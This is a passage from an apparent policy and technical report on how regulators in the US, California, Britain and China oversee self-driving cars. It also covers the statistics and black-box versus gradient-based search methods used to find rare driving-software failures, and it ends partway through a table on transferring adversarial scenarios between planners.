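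In Austin, the school district found many of the violations with cameras on its own buses. Companies do not need NHTSA's approval to install a software correction, so the agency had to learn whether this one worked from how the vehicles behaved on public roads. A bus with its stop arm out is easy to stage on a test track, and a regulator with the power to demand a demonstration could have tested the new software with the bus in various positions and lighting conditions, without seeing any code.

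### Exemptions for vehicles without a steering wheel

Federal safety standards cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and windscreen wipers. A robotaxi based on an ordinary car can meet them all, so its operator needs no federal permission to deploy it. A vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals may not meet them, and its manufacturer then has to apply for an exemption. The application gives NHTSA a rare chance to ask for evidence about an ADS before deployment.

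NHTSA grants two main kinds of exemption. A Special Exemption covers purposes such as research and demonstrations, and NHTSA grants it by letter after an exchange of questions. From 2016 to 2025, it issued these exemptions for more than 460 imported vehicles with an ADS, and since April 2025 it has also accepted applications for vehicles built in the United States. A General Exemption allows commercial use. NHTSA must publish the application, invite comments and publish its decision. One possible ground for granting a General Exemption is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that needs no exemption.

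In June 2025, NHTSA announced that it would attach an "operational authorization" to General Exemptions for vehicles with an ADS. The authorization sets out how a company may use the vehicles, and NHTSA can change it later, for example when the company wants to expand its service. This suits software that changes every few months, and it lets NHTSA ask for new evidence at each step. On 31 July 2026, NHTSA published a request for comments on interim guidance that describes the information it would find most helpful in an application. It hopes to avoid the lengthy follow-up questions that delayed earlier applications. The guidance doesn't oblige anyone to supply more than the law already requires.

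Tesla certified that its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, met all applicable standards, rather than waiting for an exemption. It began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes the inquiry's purpose as examining the process and technical data behind the certification, including how far Tesla had relied on treating some standards as inapplicable.

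NHTSA is also rewriting old standards so that driverless vehicles no longer need wipers or a gear display. These changes make sense, but fewer vehicles will need an exemption, so NHTSA will have fewer chances to ask questions before deployment. A planned standard for driving behaviour could make up for this. A listing by the Office of Management and Budget describes objective, practicable and repeatable tests that would assess an ADS's driving skills. But the rule is at an early stage, and under self-certification manufacturers would still judge their own compliance.

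In January 2025, NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme that would have given outsiders a larger role by requiring participating companies to have their safety cases and safety management independently assessed. NHTSA has since withdrawn the proposal, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA proposes updates to federal brake standards for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

### California's permits and the Cruise case

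California requires companies to get separate permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test an ADS with a safety driver, test it without one and deploy it to the public. Companies also need a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. These rules don't apply to driver assistance, so a Tesla owner can use FSD Supervised in San Francisco without the DMV having examined it.

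The DMV tightened its rules in 2026. A company must now submit a safety case before it removes the safety driver. For cars and other light vehicles, it must also complete at least 50,000 test miles before moving to each new stage. That is enough to expose frequent mistakes but too few to measure the risk of a fatal crash, since American drivers travel more than 80 million miles for each road death. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, area or speed instead of suspending its whole permit. Since July, police have been able to issue a formal notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass the notice on to the DMV.

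Permits give a state great power over a company, but they don't guarantee that the state will learn the facts. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi ran into her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

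Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, when they began meeting officials. They planned to play a video of the whole event rather than describe it themselves. The DMV maintained that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate concluded that staff had tried to play the full video, but that a poor internet connection may have prevented officials from seeing the end. On either account, Cruise's representatives did not mention the dragging. Cruise also left it out of its first written reports to NHTSA.

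The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency and asked for the full video, which it received on 13 October. Eleven days later, it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the danger to the public and the company's misrepresentation of safety information. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and it paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

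These penalties totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing the permits was far more damaging, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024. But the DMV could use its power over permits only after another agency had told it what to look for. The evidence was on Cruise's servers, and officials had to rely on what the company's staff chose to mention. They would not have had to if the rules had required Cruise to send the complete video and logs of every injury crash automatically.

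### Britain's powers, most of them still to come

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires approval before use and gives regulators unusually strong powers to find out what happens afterwards. The government will authorise a vehicle to drive itself if it meets safety principles, which must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how it drives.

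The Act allows the government to require companies to share information regularly as a condition of authorisation. Officials can also send a company a notice demanding specific information or require people to attend an interview. With a warrant, they can search premises that the company uses. The Act's terms are broad enough to cover logs and arguably the software itself, though they do not specifically mention source code or model weights.

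It also addresses the problem in the Cruise case by making it a crime for a company to give false or misleading information relevant to safety, or to withhold such information that it has a duty to provide. The penalties are heavier if someone then dies or is seriously injured. Each company must name a person responsible for the information it supplies, and that person can also be prosecuted.

Separate inspectors will investigate incidents involving automated vehicles. As in air accident investigations, their task is to find out what went wrong and reduce future risk, not to assign blame. They will be able to enter premises, take evidence and require people to answer questions. Keeping these inspectors separate is useful because an engineer may explain a mistake more openly to someone who isn't preparing a case against the company.

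The government plans to have the whole system running in the second half of 2027. It decided to start earlier with permits for pilot services that resemble taxis and buses, and it can attach conditions to these permits, including on data sharing. The wider powers to demand information, search premises and investigate incidents still depend on further regulations. It is not yet clear how willing officials will be to use these powers, or whether they will have the engineers to understand the information they collect.

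### China's mandatory standard

China published GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, on 30 July 2026. It replaces a non-binding 2024 standard (Xiao and Ge, 2026, *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*). The new standard covers passenger and goods vehicles but excludes automated parking. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028.

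Like the UN rules, the standard requires a safety management system and tests in simulation, on a track and on the road. The ADS must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human. If the person in a Level 3 car does not take over when asked, the car must be able to change lanes and stop at the roadside, or stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes that safer.

*China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, by SESEC, a European service that monitors Chinese standards, describes the standard's three checks. Assessors first review the company's ability to manage safety, then its safety documents. Finally, a third-party organisation carries out confirmatory tests. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology will enforce the standard through type approval.

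*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) lists three voluntary standards that describe the methods for these tests: GB/T 41798 for the track, GB/T 44719 for the road and GB/T 47025 for simulation. They have legal weight because the mandatory standard relies on them. China's common test methods are therefore more detailed than those in the UN regulation, which leaves each authority to decide on confirmatory tests. How easily manufacturers can prepare for the tests will depend on how much test organisations can vary the speeds, distances and surroundings.

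Published descriptions of the standard mention documents and tests, but not handing over source code or model weights. On 10 November, China's automotive standards committee also released six drafts of non-mandatory guidance on AI in vehicles for comment, including one on testing the newer end-to-end systems.

Access after a crash is also growing. Another mandatory standard, in force since January 2026, requires automated vehicles to record driving data. In September, the Supreme People's Court issued guidance that allows judges to order manufacturers to produce true and complete records when needed to establish the cause of a crash. A draft traffic law would let police obtain the data too. It would also make manufacturers liable for traffic violations committed while their ADS is driving, unless they can prove that the system was not responsible. This would give them a reason to disclose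 their logs, which they would need as evidence.

### The American argument over the UN regulation

The United States voted for the UN's global technical regulation in June 2026. NHTSA had asked for comments beforehand. The replies included two dated 23 February, one from Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit that tests products, and one from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the manufacturers of most vehicles sold in the country. The two groups disagreed on how much an outsider should examine before a company deploys an ADS. The Alliance supported the regulation but objected to much of what it would require in practice.

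Consumer Reports and the Alliance both criticised the requirement that an ADS match a "competent and careful human driver". Consumer Reports wanted NHTSA to specify how to measure this. The Alliance argued that nobody can yet do so, and preferred to require the absence of unreasonable risk. The Alliance is right that American safety standards must be objective, but "unreasonable risk" is hardly easier to measure. That test mainly postpones the judgement until NHTSA can point to actual crashes.

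Consumer Reports and the Alliance disagreed mainly about the safety case. Consumer Reports warned that without independent review, the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe enough. It suggested that NHTSA could direct an evaluation itself or require outside experts to verify the system. The Alliance replied, in effect, that a review before deployment amounts to type approval. It argued that NHTSA has neither the legal authority nor the technical staff for this, and that no country can yet assess safety cases in the depth the regulation envisages. It wanted NHTSA to audit documents instead and concentrate on what happens after deployment. If reviewers were required, the Alliance wanted companies to be able to use their own employees, provided they were sufficiently separate from the development team.

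The shortage of expertise is real, and a slow review could delay a system that would save lives. But an agency that can't judge a safety case before deployment will also struggle to judge it after a crash, so the shortage is a reason to hire engineers under either approach. The Alliance also suggested auditing the manufacturer's own tests instead of running confirmatory tests. NHTSA would then lose the step in which an outsider observes the car itself.

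The Alliance has more reason to worry about confidentiality in the United States than elsewhere. Safety cases contain design decisions and supplier details, and lawyers for crash victims can demand internal documents in court. Engineers who expect this may write about hazards less frankly. The Alliance therefore asked for confidentiality agreements and for limits on using internal safety analyses as admissions in lawsuits. Confidentiality agreements would protect trade secrets with little effect on safety. Limiting the use of safety analyses in lawsuits would be harder to justify, because American regulators see so little before deployment that the courts are one of the few places where a manufacturer has to explain its decisions.

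The two positions are easier to reconcile on crash data. The Alliance wanted to keep the existing order's thresholds and avoid reporting the same crash twice. Consumer Reports asked for more context, such as whether the car had left its ODD, whether a remote operator was involved and how many miles the fleet had driven with the ADS on. Without the mileage, a company with 50 crashes in 10 million miles would look worse than one with 10 crashes in 500,000 miles, even though the first had 5 crashes per million miles and the second had 20. NHTSA could add a monthly mileage figure to the order without requiring companies to report more crashes.

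## How many tests does it take to find a rare failure from outside?

Once cars are on the road, a regulator can use mileage figures to compare their crash rates. Before sale, a tester who can see only how the car behaves has to infer its failure rate from test runs, which takes a very large number of runs if failures are rare.

### What a series of clean runs proves

Suppose a tester draws cut-ins at random, in the proportions found in real traffic, and the car fails in a share p of them. The chance that one run is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, the tester needs so many clean runs that a car with failure rate p would have only a 5 per cent chance of producing them:

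(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the tester needs about 3/p clean runs.

If a failure occurs once in 10,000 runs on average, 1,000 runs have only a 9.5 per cent chance of showing it (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). For a 95 per cent chance, the tester needs about 30,000 runs. At one run every five minutes, a track crew would need 2,500 hours, or more than a year of 40-hour weeks. Even if the thousand or so test runs in the Dutch approval of Tesla's system had all repeated a single scenario without a failure, they would have ruled out only failure rates above about 0.3 per cent in that scenario, at 95 per cent confidence.

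These figures assume that the car never fails. If it fails once, the tester needs about 47,000 runs in total to support the same claim. Each run must also be sampled independently. Repeating one cut-in 30,000 times shows how reliably the car handles that speed and gap, but provides little evidence about other speeds and gaps.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

The classic statement of the problem is Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), published by the American research organisation RAND. It applies the same formula to miles instead of scenarios. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that automated cars are no deadlier, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, about 12.5 years.

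Measuring the death rate takes much longer. To estimate it to within 20 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, or (1.96 / 0.2)², where 1.96 is the standard multiplier for that confidence level. At the human death rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. If the cars had half the human death rate, testers would need twice the distance to observe as many deaths.

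*Driving to Safety* estimates that testing for less serious harm takes fewer miles. Human drivers have about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a system's injury rate is no higher. But a low injury rate does not guarantee a low death rate, because a system could avoid most minor collisions and still occasionally drive into a lorry at full speed.

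*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and two companies based their mileage estimates on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the formula above. RAND used the normal distribution to calculate that demonstrating a 20 per cent improvement on human drivers would take 5 billion miles, but more than 40 deaths would be expected over that distance, enough for the approximation to be reasonable.

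Fleets are now much larger. If the 2,895 robotaxis in NHTSA's Waymo inquiry each drove 150 miles a day, they would cover 275 million miles in about 21 months. But this evidence would come only after deployment, and the company would probably update the software many times during that time.

### Testing dangerous cut-ins more often

Most cut-ins are easy, so a tester who draws them at random uses nearly all the runs on situations that any competent system can handle. Importance sampling avoids this by drawing dangerous cut-ins more often than they occur in traffic and then correcting the results for the difference.

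Let P(x) be the probability of a concrete scenario x in real traffic and q(x) the probability with which the tester draws it. After n runs, the estimated failure rate is:

(1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here I(xᵢ) is 1 if the car fails in run i and 0 otherwise. The weight P/q corrects for the unnatural sampling.

Suppose one cut-in in 100 leaves a gap of less than 10 metres, and the car crashes in one in 100 of these but never in the others. Its overall failure rate is one in 10,000. If the tester chooses short gaps for half the runs, they are 50 times as common in the test as in traffic, so the tester gives each crash a weight of 1/50, or 0.02. In 1,000 runs, about 500 have short gaps and about five of those end in a crash. The estimate is 5 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.0001, which is the true rate. The chance of seeing at least one crash is more than 99 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent if short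 gaps were as rare in the test as in traffic.

The method works less well if the tester is wrong about which situations are dangerous. Suppose the car also occasionally fails to detect a white trailer that cuts in 40 metres ahead. The tester has halved the number of runs with wide gaps, so each crash among them has a weight of about 2. A single such crash would make the estimate about 20 times higher. More likely, there would be none in 500 runs and the estimate would be too low. The formula is correct on average as long as q is above zero wherever the car can fail, but a tester who leaves out wide gaps or white trailers will never find this failure.

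A tester can also use early runs to learn where failures are likely. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) applies this to a simple simulation of one car following another, for which 100 million random draws had given an estimated failure rate of 0.845 per cent. A statistical model learned to recognise the small region at the edge of the parameter space where the failures occurred. In a second example, with a drone, the learned region left out some of the failures.

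### Searching for the worst cut-in

A tester who wants to find a failure, but doesn't need to measure how common it is, can search for one. The tester has to score each run, for example by the smallest distance between the two cars, and can then use near misses to choose what to test next.

Bayesian optimisation suits tests in which each run is slow or expensive. The tester begins with perhaps ten cut-ins at different speeds and gaps. A program fits a statistical model to the results, which predicts the smallest distance between the cars for every untried combination and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. For one combination it might predict 2 metres, give or take 0.5, and for another 4 metres, give or take 3. The second looks safer on average but could turn out worse, so the program may choose it for the next run. The program updates the model with the result and repeats the process.

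Evolutionary search needs more runs but no such model. The program simulates perhaps 50 cut-ins, keeps the ten with the smallest distances and combines them, for example by taking the speed from one and the gap from another. It also makes small random changes, then runs the new cut-ins and again keeps those with the smallest distances. AV-Fuzzer, a tool cited in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), searches this way.

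A program trained by reinforcement learning can control the other car throughout the run. Every tenth of a second, it chooses whether to brake, accelerate or change lanes, and it receives a reward if the tested car crashes. Over many runs, it may learn to cut in, wait until the tested car begins to swerve and then block its escape. Testers have to limit what the program may do, or it will learn to cause crashes that no driver could avoid.

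These searches produce examples of failures but not a failure rate. Subset simulation provides both by dividing a rare event into several more common ones. The tester simulates 1,000 random cut-ins and keeps the tenth that come closest to a crash, then generates variations of those that are at least as close and repeats the process. If a tenth of the runs at the fourth stage end in a crash, the failure rate is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. This takes about 4,000 runs instead of 30,000. *From Research to Practice* (2026) reports that industry testers say they already use similar techniques, but that scenarios with many parameters remain difficult.

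Each of these methods can miss failures. Neurohr and colleagues question whether an optimiser will reliably reach every separate region of dangerous scenarios. It might find many crashes involving short gaps but never test the white trailer, especially if the car keeps a comfortable distance from every other vehicle in similar scenarios.

### From a thousandfold speed-up to a commercial lorry

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with importance sampling. Most vehicles in their simulated traffic behaved like real drivers in recordings. At selected moments, a trained network could make one vehicle do something dangerous, and the researchers weighted each resulting crash by how likely that behaviour was in real traffic.

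Ordinary reinforcement learning had failed at this kind of task because almost nothing happens in most traffic. The team removed the uneventful moments from the training data. In one experiment, this cut 99.3 per cent of the time steps, and the network could learn from the rest.

On a simulated two-lane motorway, the tested system crashed about once in 6 million drives of 400 metres. Estimating that rate to within 30 per cent by random sampling requires about 30 crashes, or 190 million drives. The researchers' method needed an average of 91,000 drives, about 2,100 times fewer. For drives of 25 kilometres, it needed about 940 times fewer than random sampling.

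They also drove a real Lincoln with Autoware, an open-source driving system, on two test tracks while a simulator supplied the other traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other, instead of more than 20 million on each. These figures exclude the simulations used to train the network beforehand. Because the other vehicles were virtual, the experiment also provides little evidence of how well the car's sensors would detect real ones. Training the network a different way led to an underestimate of the crash rate, so a regulator would need to check the sampling program as well as the car.

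Until recently, it was uncertain whether such methods would work on commercial software. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning software of a self-driving lorry in a simulation where another vehicle cut in ahead of it. The researchers added errors to the other vehicle's position before it reached the planner. In 2,000 runs with random errors, which took 26 hours, the lorry never crashed. By the 3/p rule, this shows only that it crashes in fewer than about 0.15 per cent of such runs.

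The researchers then tried two searches, each trained on 1,000 runs. The first, a reinforcement learning program, trained for nine hours and then caused crashes in 95 per cent of 300 new runs, but it relied on very unlikely errors and tended to repeat similar patterns. The second used a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to produce more plausible and varied errors. It caused nine crashes in 300 runs, at about 50 cents of computing time each. In four of the crashes, the lorry could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision, so only the other five were failures of the planner.

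This is good evidence that a search can find weaknesses that thousands of random runs miss, even in robust software. It does not show how often lorries would crash on the road, because the researchers based the errors on an assumed limit for sensor accuracy, not on measurements from a real sensor. The search program treated the planner as a black box, but the team still needed to run the planner in a simulator and alter its inputs. Engineers from Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving lorries, took part in the study.

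*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a black-box examination that an independent body could run. The first half resembles a driving test, and the second uses importance sampling in simulated traffic to estimate the crash rate. The examination includes ordinary situations because more than 90 per cent of automated vehicles' crashes happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, according to a study cited in the paper.

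Part II (2026) describes a driving test of 14 skills. The researchers grade each cut-in by how hard the car must brake to avoid a collision, then run it three times. The standard is strict, since one collision is enough to fail, but a car with an occasional fault can still easily pass all three runs.

### Four open autopilots

Testers can also calculate where a system is likely to fail. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this for four open-source autopilots: Apollo, Autoware, and those supplied with the Carla and LGSVL simulators. They focused on the moment when a car decides to go rather than wait. From each autopilot's braking and acceleration, they calculated the minimum distance it needed to merge, change lanes or cross a junction safely. They then tested distances above and below that minimum.

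| Scenario | Test cases | Defects | Crashes among the defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 4,687 | 781 (17%) | 781 |
| Changing lanes | 5,967 | 1,282 (21%) | 403 |
| Crossing at a yield sign | 3,622 | 1,819 (50%) | 221 |
| Crossing at traffic lights | 230 | 80 (35%) | 0 |
| Total | 14,506 | 3,962 (27%) | 1,405 |

The other defects included software failures, blocking the road and stopping inside a junction. Autoware showed no lane-changing defects, but only because it did not change lanes in any of the 381 tests.

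Tests at widely spaced distances can miss a crash. In one set of tests, Carla's autopilot had to join a main road at a junction, with the road ahead clear and another car approaching. It waited if the car was less than about 14 metres from the merging point and merged safely if the car was more than about 24 metres away, but between those distances it pulled out and crashed. The researchers began with steps of 40 metres, which would have shown safe behaviour at both 0 and 40 metres. They found the crashes by testing at smaller steps wherever the autopilot's decision changed from waiting to going.

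The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, so the 27 per cent is not an estimate of how often these systems fail in traffic. Commercial developers may also build their systems with more care. Li and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that their results agree with real-life observations, and that automated driving is still far from offering acceptable safety guarantees. Their method required more than black-box access. For three autopilots, they took the braking and acceleration from published definitions, and they changed how Autoware schedules its tasks so that repeating a test would give the same result. An outsider could measure a finished car's braking on a track but could not remove the randomness from its software.

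### When has a car passed?

No system can avoid every collision, so a crash in testing does not always mean the car should fail. Myers and Saigol (2020) propose two kinds of rule in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*. A car fails outright if it causes a collision while everyone else is behaving reasonably. For crashes that start with someone else's mistake, the regulator sets a tolerable rate per hour and divides it by how often the scenario occurs.

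If a regulator tolerates one serious crash from cut-ins per 10 million hours, and a car meets one cut-in an hour, the limit is one serious crash per 10 million cut-ins. A car that crashed seriously in one of every 10,000 cut-ins would be 1,000 times over that limit, yet 1,000 random test runs would probably not produce a single serious crash.

The regulator also has to decide who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the limit is one serious crash in 10 million runs and a car completes 10 million without one. A car exactly at the limit would have a 37 per cent chance of doing the same, so the result does not show that the car is safe enough. Showing that would take about 30 million runs without a serious crash.

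If the regulator instead presumes that the car is safe, even two crashes in 10 million runs are not enough evidence to fail it, because a car exactly at the limit would have two or more crashes about 26 per cent of the time. (Myers and Saigol give 18 per cent, which is the chance of exactly two.) The same car could pass or fail depending on what the regulator presumes. The burden of proof should fall on the manufacturer, which has the software and can run the simulations.

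### What an outsider with a car and a track lacks

Outside testers are limited most by how few tests they can run. A track crew can probably manage only dozens of runs per scenario, and fifty random runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 6 per cent. Bayesian optimisation can work well with so few runs if the car's behaviour changes smoothly with speed and gap, but it is poorly suited to finding a narrow band of failures or a fault that occurs only occasionally.

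An outsider also lacks a trustworthy simulation of the car, because the manufacturer has the driving software and the data needed to model the sensors. More runs do not correct a simulator's mistakes. If the simulated cameras always detect a white trailer that the real cameras sometimes miss, that failure will not appear in any number of runs.

The distribution of traffic is easier to obtain, because researchers have published recordings of real driving. But these may come from other roads or countries, and any error in the distribution makes the estimated failure rate wrong too. In the earlier example, if short-gap cut-ins are twice as common as the tester believes, the car's true failure rate is twice the estimate.

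Regulators can publish a pass mark that outsiders can use without access to the software. The EU formula for whether a car can avoid a crash when another vehicle cuts in already lets them judge a single run. For rare failures, they would also need an agreed limit on how often the car may crash and an agreed level of confidence that it stays within that limit.

Feng and colleagues' track experiment comes closest to overcoming the shortage of runs, since a crew could complete 156 drives in a few weeks. But the researchers were able to feed virtual traffic into Autoware because it is open-source. With a commercial car, a tester would need the manufacturer to provide a way to feed in virtual traffic, or equipment that makes the car's cameras and radar detect vehicles that aren't there.

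## What does access to the inside add to the search for failures?

An outsider with a car and a track can do only a few test runs. A tester who can examine the inside of the driving software can calculate which small change to a scenario would bring the car closer to a crash, instead of trying out many changes. In experiments, this has saved less work, and less consistently, than the large saving expected in theory.

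### The search as an optimisation problem

Suppose a tester wants to find a cut-in that makes the tested car crash. The tester describes the other vehicle's path by 20 points with two coordinates each, so there are 40 numbers to choose. If τ is this path and e(τ) is the path the tested car drives in response, the tester looks for the τ that minimises

J(τ) = D(τ, e(τ)) + λR(τ)

D is the smallest distance between the two vehicles during the run. R is a penalty for implausible motion, such as leaving the road or accelerating harder than a real car can, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. If λ is too small, the search produces motion that no car could perform, and if it is too large, the other vehicle drives sensibly and never comes close.

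To improve the path, the tester needs the gradient of J, which has 40 numbers, one for each coordinate. From outside, the tester can estimate it by finite differences, which takes 41 runs: one with the original path and one with each coordinate shifted slightly. A hundred improvements would take 4,100 runs, or more than eight 40-hour weeks on a track at five minutes a run. The estimates would also be poor, because the robots in Euro NCAP's tests hold a car's path only to within 5 centimetres, and that error could hide the effect of a small shift.

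If the simulator and the driving software are both differentiable, meaning that a program can calculate how a small change in any input changes the output, the tester needs only one forward and one backward pass. The forward pass simulates the run, and the backward pass works back through that calculation to produce all 40 numbers at once.

This comparison exaggerates the value of opening the software, for two reasons. Bayesian optimisation and evolutionary search do not estimate gradients, so they don't need 41 runs per step. And much of the gradient has nothing to do with the driving software, as the chain rule shows:

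dD/dτ = ∂D/∂τ + (∂D/∂e) × (de/dτ)

The term ∂D/∂τ is the effect of moving the other vehicle while the tested car keeps to its path. Anyone who has recorded the run can calculate it from geometry. Only de/dτ, the tested car's reaction, depends on the driving policy, the part of the software that decides what the car does. If the car uses cameras, calculating this reaction also requires differentiating through the program that draws the simulated images.

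### Early experiments with and without gradients

Wang, Pun and colleagues (2021) showed in *AdvSim* that a tester can find failures without gradients. They took recorded traffic scenes, changed the path of one nearby vehicle and altered the lidar data to match. They then ran four complete driving stacks on the altered scenes, treating each stack as a black box. For one stack, P3, the share of scenes in which the planned path led to a collision within five seconds rose from 8.5 to 32 per cent.

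The researchers also compared search methods on P3. Bayesian optimisation produced collisions in 28.5 per cent of scenes, using 75 runs of the software per scene. A method that estimates gradients from outside the software reached 19.1 per cent with 400 runs, and an evolutionary search reached 23.3 per cent with 1,600. The researchers attribute Bayesian optimisation's better result to having few numbers to choose and a score that did not change smoothly with them. Collisions were probably easier to cause than they would be on the road, because each stack planned once and could not react as the scene unfolded.

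*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) describes STRIVE, a method that uses gradients without access to the planner's internals. STRIVE relies on a network trained on recorded traffic. The network represents each vehicle's movement as a short list of numbers and can turn such a list back into plausible driving. STRIVE searches over these lists, so it rarely proposes movements unlike those of real drivers. The same network predicts the tested car's path. At each step, STRIVE runs the real planner, uses the result to correct the prediction, and calculates gradients through the prediction instead of the planner.

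A simple rule-based planner crashed in 1.2 per cent of the original scenes and 27.4 per cent of the altered ones, and a safe way out existed in 87 per cent of those crashes. Many of the crashes happened because the planner could not change lanes. The researchers had built the planner and knew about this limitation, but the search exposed it without using that knowledge. Estimating the gradients from outside would have been about 40 times slower, taking several hours per scenario.

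The most direct test of whether the policy's own gradients help comes from Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022), in *KING*. Their planner received a simplified view of the road from above, so they could differentiate through the entire simulation. They gave each method 180 seconds of computing time for each of 240 scenarios:

| Search method | Access to the driving policy | Scenarios with a crash | Seconds per step |
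|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | Run it | 66.7% | 1.38 |
| Evolutionary search, the best of five black-box methods | Run it | 68.3% | 1.40 |
| Gradients through the vehicles' motion only | Run it | 82.5% | 1.90 |
| Gradients through the motion and the policy | Open it | 75.8% | 3.27 |

The gradients from the vehicles' motion helped the search. Adding the policy's gradients made each step 72 per cent slower, and the search found fewer crashes in the 180 seconds available. Finite differences would have been too slow, since each vehicle's path consisted of 160 numbers and a single step would have taken longer than that time limit.

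But this planner was easy to defeat. Random search made it crash in two-thirds of the scenarios, and it crashed on about 17 per cent of ordinary routes through busy junctions. Hanselmann and colleagues expect a planner's gradients to matter more when the planner is harder to defeat. This is plausible, because a good planner avoids most vehicles that just steer towards it, so the search has to exploit how the planner reacts.

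Cameras make the gradients less reliable. *RADIUM* (Dawson, Parashar and Fan, 2024) ran the same search with and without gradients on a range of robots, drones and simulated cars, and used the failures it found to improve each system. The gradient-based methods produced more robust systems when no cameras were involved, but on systems with cameras, an existing gradient-based method did no better than one without gradients. This is probably because the image changes abruptly when one object moves in front of another, and gradients describe abrupt changes badly. The paper's own method was more robust because it could reject large steps caused by bad gradients.

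### Searching against end-to-end planners

For an end-to-end planner that takes in camera images, the search also has to produce realistic video. *Challenger* (2025) avoids most of this work by not running the planner during the search, so it creates video only for the final scenario. A generator proposes paths for one other vehicle, and a scoring program ranks paths higher if they pass close to the tested car's recorded path without touching it. The method then varies the best paths and repeats the process.

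The researchers showed the videos to four planners, which collided 9.6 to 27.1 times as often as on ordinary scenes. The collision rates were still low, at 1 to 7 per cent of samples, and the planners could not react to what happened after they had planned. But the test required no gradients or other access to the planners' internals.

Most other recent methods also treat the driving policy as a black box. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) records how the tested car drives through a scene, designs a path to intercept the car and reruns the scene. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) trains a generator to place vehicles in dangerous starting positions, using only a score for how critical each simulated run became. *KG-ASG* (2026) allows up to five rounds of correction, based on the tested car's path, the type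 of failure and the smallest distance. Its researchers warn that success rates from tests without a reacting car are misleading, because a real planner can brake or choose another path.

Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) used the planner's internals in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*. Generating six-camera video of one scene took 1.4 hours on a graphics processor. A search that ran the real planner on every candidate would need about 60 videos per scene, or roughly 4,300 processor-hours for 50 scenes.

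The researchers therefore built a stand-in that needed less computation. They copied the part of the network that plans the path, left its weights unchanged, and trained a small adapter to feed it the positions of vehicles and lanes instead of images. Using gradients computed through the stand-in to search for 50 scenes took about 30 processor-hours, and producing the final videos took another 70. When the researchers ran the original planners on the videos, SparseDrive crashed in 32 of the 50 scenes and DiffusionDrive in 26.

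The search took about 140 times less computation, but it is unclear how much of this saving was due to gradients. Most of it must have come from not producing video, which a black-box search on the same stand-in would also have avoided. Seyam and colleagues did not try such a search. They did need a copy of the planner's weights, which a tester with only the finished car does not have. On ordinary scenes, the stand-in predicted only a little over half of the real planners' collisions, so the search probably missed many weaknesses.

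### Do scenarios found on one planner defeat another?

A tester who can't inspect a car's proprietary planner can search for failures on a surrogate model, an open planner used in its place, and then try the resulting scenarios on the real car. This saves money because the costly search runs on software that anyone can download. It works only if the two planners fail in some of the same scenarios.

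Wang, Pun and colleagues measured this for their four stacks. IL is a network that imitates human driving, PLT is modular, and NMP and P3 are end-to-end planners with readable intermediate results. Each row of the table shows the stack for which the researchers designed the scenarios, and each column shows how often a stack's planned path led to a collision:

| Scenarios designed for | IL | NMP | PLT | P3 |
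|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original scenes) | 20.4% | 14.5% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
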